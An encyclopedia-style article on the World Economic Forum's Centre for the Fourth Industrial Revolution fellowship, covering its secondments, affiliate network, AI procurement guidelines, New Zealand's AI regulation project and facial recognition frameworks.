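# The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Fellowship

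## The centre and how its secondments work

The World Economic Forum opened the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), a technology-policy office, in San Francisco in 2017. Its fellowship relied on secondment, in which a government, company or university lent the centre a member of staff for a limited time but remained that person's employer. Fellows worked with Forum employees on governance frameworks, which are guidelines, questions and procedures for using or regulating a technology. These frameworks usually had no legal force. They covered subjects including AI, drones, blockchain, precision medicine and connected devices.

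### The Forum and its San Francisco office

The Forum is a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Member and partner companies provide most of its money. It cannot make law, so whatever its staff and fellows draft takes effect only if a government or company adopts it.

The centre owes its name to Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder. He argued that steam power, electricity and computers had each brought about an industrial revolution and that a fourth was under way. *Welcome to the Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Lashinsky, 2016) summarised the technologies driving it as sensors and artificial intelligence. Schwab expected the change to raise incomes around the world, but warned that it could also disrupt labour markets and widen inequality.

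The Forum held a launch event for the centre on 10 October 2016, which it called an opening in the World Economic Forum's *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016). The office itself did not open until 24 March 2017, according to Cheney's *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'* (2017). The centre's first head was Murat Sönmez, the Forum's chief business officer and a member of its managing board, who had joined the Forum in 2014 after 25 years in Silicon Valley. Speakers at the October event included Marc Benioff, who ran the software company Salesforce and sat on the Forum's board of trustees, and Penny Pritzker, then the US commerce secretary.

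The centre planned to include fellows from the beginning. In Reuters' *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016), Sönmez forecast that 50 to 60 people would be working on about ten projects by the end of 2017. Roughly half would be full-time staff, and the rest would include fellows and others from industry, academia and government. Lashinsky reported a similar split but described the fellows as coming "from the local community", which suggests a Bay Area programme. Within two years the centre was recruiting from governments on several continents.

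### From sending organisation to project

Governments usually began by joining the centre as partners. By June 2018 Bahrain, India, Japan, Rwanda and the United Kingdom had done so, and 61 businesses and start-ups had joined as partners or members. According to a World Economic Forum press release from that month, *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), Brazil and Denmark would each send a fellow to San Francisco. The United Arab Emirates joined at the same time to develop a national data protocol, but the Forum mentioned no Emirati fellow. Joining was therefore a separate decision from sending a fellow, so the number of fellows can't be inferred from the number of partners.

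In a January 2019 release, the World Economic Forum (2019) said more than 80 businesses were working with the network and named Amazon Web Services, Deloitte, Netflix and Visa among the newest. It did not say which of the businesses had lent staff. Canada's innovation minister referred in the same release specifically to a partnership with the "fellowship programme".

A fellow's project depended on the sender's interests. The centre grouped its work into portfolios, each covering a technology or a policy field. Brazil and Denmark both joined the portfolio on the internet of things, the network of everyday and industrial devices that exchange data. Brazil wanted to build up its connected-device industry in farming, health, cities and manufacturing, while Denmark wanted to use the devices, together with satellite data, to cut greenhouse gas emissions. According to AI Forum New Zealand, a membership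 body for the country's AI sector, New Zealand sent its fellow in 2019 to work on how governments could approach AI regulation.

Universities recruited more openly. McGill University in Montreal advertised places to its own academics and listed the portfolios they could apply to. The 2019–20 list included at least nine, from drones to digital trade. The next year's list had four: data policy, blockchain and digital currency, AI and machine learning, and a combined portfolio for connected devices, smart cities and robotics. For the 2019–20 round, a McGill committee and representatives of the centre chose the fellows jointly.

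Forum employees headed the portfolios. Jeff Merritt ran connected devices, and Anne Toth ran data policy. A fellow so joined a team under a Forum manager, although the Forum's announcements do not specify how much authority fellows had over individual projects.

The clearest public terms on pay and length also come from Montreal. McGill University's *2020-21 Resident Fellowships for Pre-Tenure Faculty* (2020) offered two fellowships of nine to twelve months to academics who did not yet have permanent posts. McGill would keep paying their full salaries and reimburse their relocation expenses, so the centre would gain researchers without putting them on its payroll.

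A private donor paid for at least part of McGill's involvement. LittleSis, a database of links between influential people and organisations, reproduces an announcement of a gift to the university that included $250,000 for its faculty to take part. It is unclear from the announcement whether the money went on salaries, moving costs or a fee to the Forum.

The terms for governments and companies remain largely unknown. In its 2018 and 2019 releases, the Forum did not specify salary arrangements, the length of postings, any partner fee, or whether fellows worked full-time or part-time. No contract or budget for a government or company fellow appears to be public. Seconded staff remain employed by the organisation that sends them, so that organisation probably paid their salaries, as McGill did. It is unclear whether senders also paid the Forum, which is relevant to later criticism of company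 funding.

In return, the sender mostly received access and advice. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (2022) told a member of the public that the purpose of the country's project was primarily to learn from a range of experts, to get advice on public consultation, risk assessment and a centre for excellence, and to share New Zealand's experience with Forum members. It added that the country had not signed up to any AI commitments or standards through the Forum. A sending government could also steer the centre's attention towards its own problems and try out a draft before others did. McGill stressed the chance for young academics to work with colleagues from industry, government and policy.

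### The four phases of a project

The Forum's December 2018 network brochure divided a project into four phases: opportunity mapping, framework development, prototyping and testing, and scaling up. The projects the Forum announced around that time show what each phase involved and where a fellow could help.

Opportunity mapping is the search for a technology whose rules are missing or out of date, and for partners who want to address the problem. Sönmez told Reuters in 2016 that many policies and regulations were older than the internet and that policymakers did not know what to do. A government fellow could bring a specific case of this problem, as with Denmark's interest in emissions.

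During framework development, the team drafts the policy through what the centre calls co-design, in which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups write it together. At this stage a fellow worked in the drafting group and served as a link to colleagues at home. The World Economic Forum gave the second role as the reason for the Brazilian and Danish postings, which were meant to help knowledge pass between each government and the project.

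During prototyping and testing, a government or company pilots the draft before wider use. The sending organisation was a natural candidate because it already employed someone who knew the text. In January 2019, the World Economic Forum listed several pilots, most of them still at the planning stage. Colombia was to test a framework for balancing anonymity and transparency on blockchains, and the United Kingdom was to test guidelines for government use of AI. A large insurance company was to apply a safety and security protocol for industrial devices.

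Scaling up means trying to get other governments or companies to adopt a framework that has been piloted successfully. The Forum's main example was Rwanda, where it credited the network with helping to write the world's first "agile" drone regulation, meaning rules that can adapt as the technology changes. It was extending that work across Africa and Asia. This is the Forum's own account, from a release written for Davos, and it is weak evidence of how much of the regulation came from the centre and how much from Rwandan officials.

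The phases also took longer than some postings. A fellow who came for nine to twelve months could easily leave before a pilot began, and Forum staff, a successor or the government at home would then do the later work. Some projects stopped early. New Zealand's, for example, ended in July 2021 without a framework, which the ministry attributed to the pandemic.

### Other fellowships with similar names

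The Forum uses the word "fellow" for several other positions. The *André Hoffmann Fellowship for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* is the easiest to confuse with the secondments because its holders also work with the centre's network. It is a two-year research post for early-career academics, who split their time between the Forum and a university and keep an academic supervisor. It is meant to build lasting research ties between the two institutions, whereas a seconded civil servant represented a government's interest in a policy project.

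Global Leadership Fellows are the Forum's own staff, not seconded from outside organisations. Global Future Council fellows belong to the Forum's expert advisory groups. The title "World Economic Forum fellow" in a biography could refer to any of these, so it does not by itself show that the person worked on a project in San Francisco.

### From one hub to a network of local hosts

In June 2018 the Forum was planning to add centres in Japan, China and India to the one in San Francisco. The following January, Colombia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates launched the first affiliate centres, which local bodies host and run. San Francisco served as the network's headquarters. With an affiliate, a government could set up a team at home and use the Forum's name, contacts and draft frameworks, instead of sending one official abroad for a year.

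By 2026 that arrangement had become the main one. The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists 24 centres in 18 countries, 15 of which opened in 2024 or later. San Francisco, Japan and China are not on the list, and Colombia's present centre, in Medellín, dates from 2024. The Forum describes the members as independent and offers them expert networks, strategic guidance, shared branding and international visibility.

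Most hosts are public bodies. Ministries run the centres in Rwanda, Oman, Qatar and Ukraine, a government innovation agency runs Israel's, and Ho Chi Minh City's People's Committee runs Viet Nam's. More universities now host centres. The University of Pretoria hosts South Africa's, and Imperial College London set up the first one in the United Kingdom with the Forum and the British science department, according to *Imperial and World Economic Forum announce new Centre for AI-Driven Innovation*. VivaTech, which organises a technology fair, hosts the centre in Paris. The Forum itself hosts India's main centre.

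Companies take part mainly as partners of individual centres. The Indian centre's partners include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mahindra, as well as several ministries and state governments. The Azerbaijani centre's include Apple, Siemens and the state oil company SOCAR. The Forum doesn't explain what partners pay or contribute, so the lists may include both large funders and organisations that only attended a few workshops.

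The work has changed along with the hosts. Serbia's centre, which is based in the government's IT office, coordinated the drafting of a law on electronic sick leave and its supporting regulations, as well as the development of the software. It also consulted more than 500 people and organisations on the text, and a visiting fellow in California could hardly have done all this. Saudi Arabia's centre stayed closer to the old method by running the first national pilot of a Forum framework, the Quantum Economy Blueprint, and then publishing policy recommendations. Other projects have little to do with governance frameworks. Azerbaijan's centre enrolled 52,500 people in online courses, and Malaysia's helped to fund start-ups. The centres reported all these results themselves.

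In the same report, "fellowship" also has a new meaning, as part of the name of the AI Fellowship Programme run by the centres in Rwanda, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The programme aims to strengthen cooperation on AI among countries of the global South. It brings together experts, policymakers and innovators, who met at a boot camp during AI Week in Dubai. Since then the three centres have documented how their countries use AI, explored joint work on AI governance and considered whether to expand One Million Prompters, a scheme to teach a million people to use AI tools within three years.

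This exchange differs from the San Francisco fellowship in almost every practical respect. It runs between affiliate centres, with no central office to receive the fellows. The World Economic Forum does not mention lending staff, postings of several months or a draft framework for a government to pilot.

### Present status and new names

The last San Francisco secondments on public record were for the academic year 2021–22. McGill University again sponsored two fellows for nine to twelve months, but because of its pandemic ban on international travel, they were to start remotely and possibly spend a few months in the Forum's offices later. The Forum still holds events in the city, including a technology retreat for more than 360 senior leaders in June 2025. Its 2026 account of the network does not mention seconded fellows in San Francisco. The programme has probably lapsed, though the Forum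 does not seem to have announced its end, and arrangements with individual governments or companies could have continued without publicity.

The Forum itself has also stopped using the centre's name, most likely between April 2024 and June 2026. The Forum's recruitment notice *Lead, Strategic Integration, C4IR* still advertised a post at the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, with a deadline of 25 April 2024. By June 2026 the Forum was crediting the staff who manage the network to a Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation, and several AI specialists to a Centre for AI Excellence. Its 2026 video page, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network*, also carries the first of these names. The Forum has given no public reason for the change, which may reflect a division of the old centre's work as much as a renaming.

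The network and many of its affiliates, such as C4IR Rwanda and C4IR Serbia, still use the older name. The Paris affiliate is called the European Centre for AI Excellence and is separate from the Forum's own Centre for AI Excellence.

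## Guidelines for governments buying AI

In November 2018 the World Economic Forum began a project called "Unlocking public sector AI" to help governments buy AI systems quickly and responsibly. The project led to the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), published on 8 June 2020, and the Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), a toolkit for governments anywhere, published three days later.

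### Why buying rules can govern AI

Public procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from outside suppliers. The buyer usually publishes a request for proposals, scores the bids and signs a contract with the winner. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend about 12% of their GDP this way on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022).

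A contract is legally binding, unlike a governance framework. If a ministry copies a guideline on bias testing into its contract, the supplier must carry out the tests, even if parliament has passed no law requiring them. The Forum also hoped to influence the wider market. It argued in the toolkit's guidelines that government purchasing often shapes markets in their early stages, and that governments could set a baseline while industry was still debating its own standards.

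Buying rules only work for systems that governments buy. In 2022 the World Economic Forum noted that Transparência Brasil, a group that monitors government, had counted 44 AI tools in the Brazilian public sector. Public bodies had built at least 33 in-house, and five came from non-commercial partnerships with universities and research institutes, so buying rules would have covered six at most. The Forum therefore recommended the same risk assessments for in-house systems, but a government would need some other rule to enforce them.

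### The fellows and companies behind the toolkit

Two of the toolkit's five lead authors were seconded fellows. Sabine Gerdon came from the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Julián Torres Santeli from the Canadian AI practice of the consultancy Deloitte. The others were Eddan Katz, who led the project for the Forum, Emilie LeGrand, a student fellow from McGill University, and Gordon Morrison of the software company Splunk. Morrison, who was not a fellow, was Splunk's director of government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A third seconded fellow, Michael Costigan of Salesforce, is listed as a contributor.

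The World Economic Forum held the project's workshops in partnership with Splunk and thanked people it had met over 18 months in eight cities, including San Francisco and Dalian. Contributors included five more Splunk employees, three more Deloitte employees, Google Cloud's head of AI policy, officials from Britain, Bahrain and Dubai, and researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Forum did not record who drafted which passage, so readers cannot trace a clause to a particular company.

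### What the toolkit contains

The toolkit centres on ten guidelines. Buyers should describe their problem instead of specifying a product, assess the public benefit and the risks before inviting bids, fit the purchase into any national AI strategy, and write the relevant law into the tender. They should check that usable data exist, disclose known flaws in the data, and assemble a team with varied expertise. The last three guidelines cover accountability and transparency, the supplier's involvement after delivery, and fair competition.

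The World Economic Forum published a more practical workbook alongside the guidelines. It contains eight yes-or-no risk questions, a checklist for each guideline, and sample tender requirements with about 70 points to look for in suppliers' answers. It also has workshop slides and five case studies.

The best result in the case studies comes from Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which supervises 23,000 garages that test whether vehicles are roadworthy. The agency worked with a supplier to group garages by how they conducted their tests and give each one a risk score. Examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by half. But the agency had not asked for AI in its tender, and the Forum does not show that the agency had the guidelines when it made its choices. The case is therefore better evidence that the model is useful than that the toolkit is.

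India's patent office required bidders' models to be 75% accurate without defining accuracy or supplying historical data, and dropped the requirement after bidders objected. The Forum's influence is easiest to see at Dubai's electricity and water authority. After a four-day workshop with the Forum in October 2019, the authority set up a senior committee to check AI tenders against the guidelines.

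### A benefits office works through the questions

Suppose a benefits office wants to buy a system that predicts which claims are fraudulent. Under the guidelines, it would start with an impact assessment before inviting bids. The workbook gives a similar example of a harm to look for, an unemployment system that wrongly denies a benefit to people who qualify. Senior managers should approve the assessment, and the office should include the results in its tender and ask bidders how they would reduce the risks.

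The office would also answer the eight risk questions, which the World Economic Forum links to specific tender requirements. The table shows plausible answers and the main points the office would then raise with bidders.

| Risk question | The office's answer | What it asks bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system for an area of public interest? | Yes, social assistance | Which part of the problem the system addresses, with extra weight for the answer |
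| Does it use or generate biographical or sensitive data? | Yes | How they will meet data-ethics rules, reduce bias and instil an ethical mindset in their developers |
| Is the office comfortable with outside hosting of the data? | No | How the office can access and control the data |
| Does it need to understand how the system processes the data? | Yes | Why AI is necessary, and which algorithms and existing products they will use |
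| Must a person validate the results? | Yes, since an error could stop a payment | Where people make the decisions, and how untrained staff can use the system |
| Does it have the skills to assess performance? | No | Evidence from earlier projects, plans for bias testing, and whether they would allow independent audits |
| Is it confident in the quality of its data? | No | What limitations they see in the data and how they would deal with them |
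| May the supplier add outside data? | No | Nothing more (a "yes" would call for evidence of consent and legal review) |

The answers also narrow the choice of product. An office that must keep its data on its own infrastructure and explain the key steps of the processing would end up with a custom or open-source system, perhaps with some off-the-shelf components. In the workbook's risk matrix, ordinary online software services are only for buyers who can host data externally and do not need to know how the software processes it. Under the checklist, the office should also require the supplier to provide a way for claimants to appeal against AI-driven decisions.

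None of the risk tool's eight answers leads to the sample requirement that a system's outputs be explainable, and the requirement for independent audits comes up only when the buyer lacks technical skills. An office with good data scientists could complete the tool without asking about audits, however vulnerable its claimants were. The checklist does cover audits and plain-language documentation, and the Forum warns that requirements not linked to any answer may still be essential, but a buyer in a hurry could easily miss them.

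### The UK government's version

Gerdon worked on both texts. The UK Government names the delivery team as Gerdon, Stefan Janusz from the Office for AI, and David Brambley-Crawshaw from the Cabinet Office. It credits the Forum's project with initiating the guidelines and refers readers to the toolkit for more detail.

The British text keeps the format of ten recommendations and most of their substance, and some sentences are almost identical. It differs mainly in tying the advice to British law and purchasing routes. Buyers have to consider the Equality Act 2010 and the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012, and can use existing framework agreements such as G-Cloud. The text then gives advice on each stage of a purchase, from planning to contract management.

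The British guidelines added a section on liability, which advises buyers to give each risk to the party best able to manage it, and another on what should happen to the system and its data when the contract ends. They left out the eight risk questions and the examples of company products. They were also less demanding than the Forum's on intellectual property and access to data.

### Provisions that help or cost a seller

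Several of the toolkit's provisions would go against the commercial interests of companies that sell AI. The World Economic Forum advises governments to seek permanent contractual ownership of the data that a system uses and produces, or at least shared ownership of the data the model generates. A supplier that wants to restrict access has to give a specific reason. These terms would make it harder for a supplier to keep a government as a customer by holding on to the government's data.

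The guidelines also give demanding advice on avoiding lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. Buyers should consider open standards and royalty-free licences, and should make sure they can reverse-engineer a system if it becomes obsolete, so someone else can maintain it. If a supplier builds a new algorithm or retrains one on government data, the department should consider owning the intellectual property.

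The UK Government's guidelines have a separate heading for lock-in but no clause on reverse engineering. They tell buyers to consider whether the buyer or the supplier should own new intellectual property, and who could make the best use of it. This version, written by three civil servants, is therefore less strict with sellers of proprietary software than the one with a Splunk executive among its lead authors, which is evidence against the idea that the companies simply dictated the toolkit.

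The Forum's text is softer on transparency, and a company with a secret model could accept its terms. It says officials should balance accountability against suppliers' trade secrets, and could accept partial disclosure where the public interest justifies secrecy. Buyers "could consider" requiring independent audits in certain scenarios. The sample tender questions allow a supplier to refuse an audit if it explains why.

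Small suppliers would gain from the advice to split large contracts, advertise widely and avoid unnecessary burdens. Other advice favours established firms. The Forum says bidders should show examples of their ethical practices from past projects, with client references, which a start-up may not have. It also suggests inviting suppliers to comment on possible criteria for scoring bids, in consultations open to everyone, but a large company can more easily spare the staff to attend. The UK Government is stricter and tells buyers not to write a technical specification to suit a particular supplier.

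The case studies show that these aims can conflict. Bahrain's government asked pre-approved suppliers to provide a first working prototype for free, and the World Economic Forum acknowledged that the supplier list was still incomplete. Both conditions are harder on small newcomers than on big firms.

Splunk's own case study is the clearest sign of a seller's interest. It covers public bodies that add AI to a system they already use, through an existing supplier and without a separate AI procurement. Splunk names three guidelines as the basis of success, those on public benefit, access to data and the data's limitations. Splunk omits the guideline on fair competition and lock-in, which a buyer who skips competitive bidding probably needs most. The guidelines module also promotes contributors' products. It presents Google Cloud's tools for explaining models as a solution to the problem of explainability,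 and uses Deloitte's data governance framework as its sample.

The toolkit's purpose also suits companies that sell AI. The Forum wanted to "unlock" government adoption of AI and told companies that sensible rules could open new markets. But it also advised buyers to choose an option without AI if that would solve the problem better.

### Announced use and measured effect

In 2022 the World Economic Forum reported pilots and other uses of the toolkit in the United Kingdom, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and India, and called it one of the most replicated projects in its network. It said Israel and Japan were "exploring" the toolkit. It did not list Colombia, where it had planned a pilot in 2020.

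The World Economic Forum's *Pilot* module on the UK names teams from the Food Standards Agency and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. The food agency built an AI tool to predict which food businesses were most likely to break hygiene rules. According to the agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, it then decided not to put the tool into live use. The agency credited its approach to guidance from the Alan Turing Institute and did not mention the Forum, so the tool may have been unrelated to the pilot.

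The two Brazilian trials, both from 2021, are better documented. São Paulo's metro wanted cameras and sensors on its trains to detect track faults before they caused delays. Over four years, track problems had caused 1,840 minutes of disruption and affected about 460,000 passengers. The Forum's affiliate centre in Brazil adapted a Canadian questionnaire for assessing the risks of automated decisions, and the metro included the main risks in its tender documents. The Forum calls this the first algorithmic impact assessment in Brazil, but did not report whether the finished system reduced delays.

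Hospital das Clínicas, Brazil's largest health complex, used the guidelines mainly to prepare its data. It set out to connect more than 60 computer systems, created new departments and began writing rules for anonymising health records. The central data store was unfinished in 2022, but its data had already helped to train a model that supports the diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. The trial shows that the toolkit could help an institution prepare for AI, but it did not test the advice on choosing a supplier.

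The people who assessed these trials had a stake in them. Rafael Carvalho de Fassio, one of the 2022 paper's two lead authors, was a fellow seconded from São Paulo's State Attorney-General's Office, and the other worked for the Brazilian centre. They conceded that "more evidence is needed" on whether public buying can push the market towards ethical AI, and the paper gives no before-and-after comparison. They proposed measures such as the number of workshops, media reports and guidelines applied in a tender. These would show how widely governments used the toolkit, but not whether the systems they bought were fairer or more accurate.

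The Forum also submitted the workbook to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as part of its comments on the agency's planned framework for managing AI risks. The submission alone does not show that NIST adopted any of the workbook's questions.

### The British guidance in 2026

The British guidelines were never legally binding, but the UK Government still had them on its website as a summary of best practice in May 2026. They refer readers to the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, but the Procurement Act 2023 governs purchases begun on or after 24 February 2025, as the UK Government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* explains. According to Bird & Bird's *Procurement of AI solutions*, the Act does not address AI, so buyers still need separate guidance.

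In PPN 017, a newer policy note on suppliers' use of AI, the government also tells commercial teams to take note of existing guidance when they buy AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government issues policy note on transparency of AI use in procurement*. The Crown Commercial Service, which helped develop the 2020 guidelines, became the Government Commercial Agency in April 2026 and offers its own guide, *Buyer's guidance*. The government does not seem to have formally withdrawn or replaced the 2020 guidelines, but a department that follows them now has to look up the current law elsewhere.

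## The New Zealand regulation project and other AI work by fellows

In 2019 New Zealand lent the centre a civil servant, Kate MacDonald, to work on whether and how governments should regulate AI, a broader question than procurement. She co-wrote a white paper in June 2020, but the project ended a year later without a tested framework. Fellows who worked on facial recognition got further, with trials at an airport and in six police agencies.

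### How New Zealand joined

MacDonald came from the Department of Internal Affairs, whose responsibilities include digital government. Her profile on the OECD's AI website, *Kate MacDonald*, describes ten years' work in cybersecurity and digital policy, including setting up the office of New Zealand's digital minister. The government had reported in October 2018 that the algorithms its agencies used had few safeguards against bias, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *NZ Government and WEF to examine AI strategy* (2019).

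The government and the Forum co-sponsored the project and held its first workshop in Wellington on 30 October 2019. More than 50 people from business, universities, civil society and Māori communities attended, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) workshop to start national conversation* (2019). The department promised a roadmap for policymakers. Alastair Farr, who led its Digital Rights and Ethics Programme, wrote that the workshop was also a chance to choose New Zealand pilots that could test parts of the roadmap. A second workshop, in San Francisco in January 2020, brought in experts from other countries.

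### A broad definition of regulation

The World Economic Forum's *Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI* (2020) had three lead authors: MacDonald, the Salesforce fellow Michael Costigan, and Lofred Madzou, who led the project for the Forum. The contributors included New Zealand academics, employees of IBM, PwC and Accenture, and three more people from Salesforce, one of them also a fellow.

People in the project disagreed about what "regulation" meant, so the authors defined it broadly as all the formal and informal rules, norms and sanctions that together shape behaviour towards a policy goal. This includes laws with fines as well as voluntary codes of practice, certificates, public education campaigns and buying rules. Many of these tools are soft law, meaning guidance and standards that steer behaviour without legal force.

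The authors expected governments to make more use of soft law because AI changes quickly and crosses both industries and borders. A law written in a hurry might be unenforceable or discourage useful products. They said, without giving a source, that New Zealand law already covered about 80% of AI issues. But they warned that existing law left some harms without a remedy and would not be fit for purpose in the future.

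They acknowledged that a softer approach would depend on greater accountability from industry, with governments possibly sharing the burden of governing the technology. They did not explain what a government should do if a company ignored the guidance. They also excluded data protection and competition policy from the project, saying that these raised separate problems. This kept the work manageable but left out two fields in which many governments already had binding powers over technology companies.

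### The three focus areas

The first focus area was a national conversation about AI to gain a "social licence", which the paper defined as people's approval for an organisation they trust to carry out potentially risky activities. According to the paper, the discussion in New Zealand would have to respect the Māori worldview, in which people are guardians of the land and of intangible things such as data. It would also have to be centred on the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding document.

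They proposed six steps for holding such a conversation. Organisers would study the context, agree on principles, decide whom to involve and how much influence participants would have, design the events, analyse the responses, and review the process with participants. They insisted that organisers be honest about how much weight people's views would carry. They also wanted the analysis to correct for vested interests and dominant voices, but did not say how.

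The second area was the government's capacity to regulate. The authors considered a new regulator for AI and a centre of excellence that would advise public bodies and companies. Participants in San Francisco objected to a single regulator because AI has too many uses for one body to understand and existing agencies already oversee some of them. The authors described the centre of excellence as "a friendly face" that would support users of AI without monitoring them or enforcing rules.

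Their list of possible functions for the centre included exposing problems in the use of algorithms, as an ombudsman might, and collecting reports of errors in commercial products. A purely advisory body would struggle to do either if agencies or companies refused to give it information. The authors left the centre's powers to a later options paper, which a small group of experts would write for the New Zealand government.

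The third area was assessing the risks and benefits of governments using AI. The project could build on a working example, the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics framework of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. Ministry officials had to use it whenever they designed a new service, and specialists advised them throughout. The ministry had begun developing the framework with a university ethicist in 2017, before the project existed, and was still piloting it in 2020.

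### The assessment guidelines

The white paper contains 12 guidelines for governments that want to build or improve such a tool, although many are addressed to the team behind a single AI system.

A team would first justify using AI at all by stating what the system is for and who should benefit. It would then identify the people with a stake in the project and give disadvantaged groups the material they need to take part. The assessment should cover human and civil rights and draw on other governments' experience. It should continue after launch, because a model that learns from new data can change in use. The paper advised governments to design the tool around specific uses and from the point of view of the project teams who would fill it in.

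The next steps are more technical. The team would explain how it ranked the risks and settled conflicts between groups, since a risk that one group accepts may be intolerable to another. It would set measures of success that cover legal compliance and users' experience as well as accuracy. It would specify each human operator's tasks, the skills they require and what could go wrong if the operator fails to do them. It would also map the data from collection to disposal, and record who is responsible for each result so that an outsider could trace an unexpected result.

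The last two guidelines apply to the whole government. It should encourage experiments, with feasibility studies and a platform for sharing results, and keep a library of assessment frameworks that records how they perform.

The authors set no level of risk at which a project should stop, so an agency could follow all 12 guidelines and still lack a rule for rejecting a system. They also wrote that any citizen should be able to challenge an AI system's decision, but none of the guidelines includes an appeal procedure. They called the list a first step and expected pilots to improve it.

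### The plan and the outcome

The pandemic interrupted the project during its second phase. The table compares the timetable in the white paper with what happened.

| Phase | Planned dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | September to December 2019 | Workshop in Wellington |
| Co-design | January to June 2020 | Workshop in San Francisco, then webinars in place of cancelled meetings; the World Economic Forum published the white paper on 29 June 2020 |
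| Testing | July to December 2020 | No published pilot results |
| Scaling | From January 2021 | Project ended in July 2021 |

In December 2021 a member of the public asked the government how it had tested the project on New Zealanders and when they could see the governance framework. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment replied in February 2022 that, because of the pandemic, the project had not reached the stage of developing a framework or consulting the public.

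The reply seems to contradict the white paper, which states that the project had already produced frameworks in all three areas. The ministry probably used "framework" to mean something more finished than a six-step plan and a list of untested guidelines. Either way, the government had not adopted a policy.

The pandemic is a credible reason for the delay, especially because the project depended on public meetings, but it is less convincing as a full explanation. An airport in Japan completed a trial of another of the centre's frameworks in mid-2020, and the police project described below ran largely online. New Zealand's officials may have had more urgent work or less interest in continuing, but the ministry gave no other reason.

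### Later New Zealand policy

The project had few visible results. The AI Forum hosted blog posts by participants on how governments could use AI responsibly and how to check that existing systems comply with the law. The forum also linked the project's emphasis on trust to a national AI strategy it was then preparing with the government. But New Zealand did not publish a national strategy until July 2025, becoming the last OECD country to do so.

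That document, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention the Forum, the project or the Treaty of Waitangi. It is mainly a plan to get businesses to adopt AI. The ministry promises a "light-touch" approach that relies on existing privacy, consumer and human rights law, with changes where new risks require them. MacDonald and her co-authors also favoured flexible tools, but the ministry names the OECD's AI principles as its ethical framework and could easily have reached this position without the project.

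The strategy uses the term "social licence" differently from the white paper, which called for governments to earn public approval by listening to people, including those who usually have little say. The ministry expects the government's own support for AI to increase social licence and attract investment.

Officials have since returned to some of the same problems. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI assurance report* advised MacDonald's old department on a framework for checking public-sector AI, including who should carry out the tests. In May 2026 the Ministry for Regulation issued guidance for regulators that use AI themselves, according to CADE's *New Zealand issues AI guidance for regulators*. This overlap does not show that the Forum's project influenced either piece of work.

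The government has also become more selective about international AI projects. *Regulatory Update Cabinet Paper On Strategic Approach To Work On AI*, a summary by the law firm Buddle Findlay, describes a proposal for the foreign ministry to assess which initiatives are most useful to New Zealand, because there were now so many.

### Facial recognition at airports

The centre began its facial recognition project in April 2019, three months after France became a partner. Sébastien Louradour, a fellow from the French government, worked on it in San Francisco. The World Economic Forum's *A Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (March 2020) dealt with "flow management", in which passengers choose to use their faces instead of tickets or documents.

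Japan then joined, and two more fellows worked on the project from the network's Japanese centre. Yusuke Inoue came from the Japanese government and Ichirou Akimoto from NEC, which sells facial recognition systems. Both were lead authors on the second part, the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2020), along with Louradour, Madzou and an employee of AFNOR Certification, a French certification body.

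Under the framework's ten principles, an airport should compare facial recognition with other options, assess the risks and measure accuracy in the laboratory and on site. It should obtain passengers' explicit consent, put up clear signs and always offer a reasonable alternative. The airport can assess itself with a questionnaire, and an outside body can then audit it.

Narita International Airport, near Tokyo, tested the questionnaire on its One ID system, which NEC supplied. One ID lets passengers walk through security and boarding without showing a passport or boarding pass. The self-assessment took six weeks, longer than planned, partly because the questions involved many departments at both the airport and NEC.

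Some of Narita's published answers were incomplete. When asked about alternatives to facial recognition, the airport discussed only fingerprint and iris scans and not the obvious alternative of having staff check documents. When asked how well the system's training data matched its passengers, it referred to public tests by the US standards agency NIST and did not describe the data. NIST's tests are better evidence of accuracy than a company's own assurances, but they don't show how well the training data matched the passengers. The exercise was useful because it exposed these gaps.

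The trial also led the project team to revise the principles, cutting them from 11 to ten. Narita recommended that other operators follow its practice of deleting facial data within 24 hours. The project was designing an external audit, but the airport saw less need for one because it considered its own procedures strong enough.

AFNOR's proposed audit covered how an organisation manages its system, but not the algorithm itself. The working group explained that nobody had settled how accurate a system had to be or how to turn fairness into a measurable requirement. A certified airport would have to set its own expected error rates and check them once the system was in use, but the certificate would not guarantee equal accuracy for every group of passengers. Parts of the scheme were unfinished, and the certificate's validity was given as one year in one chapter and three years in another.

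The World Economic Forum (2020) announced the result as a "tested toolkit and certification framework", but only the questionnaire had been tested. The authors already considered certification the right regulatory response and hoped that governments would make it compulsory after a successful pilot. The Forum later said this work ended in December 2020, the month it published the scheme, and did not name any airport that had obtained a certificate.

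### Facial recognition in police investigations

The centre began working on police use of facial recognition in November 2020 with Interpol, the Dutch police and UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. They published a first draft of best practices in October 2021, announced in the World Economic Forum's *Law Enforcement Agencies Develop Best Practices for Using Facial Recognition* (2021). Louradour was again a lead author, though he had left the Forum in September, before the pilot began.

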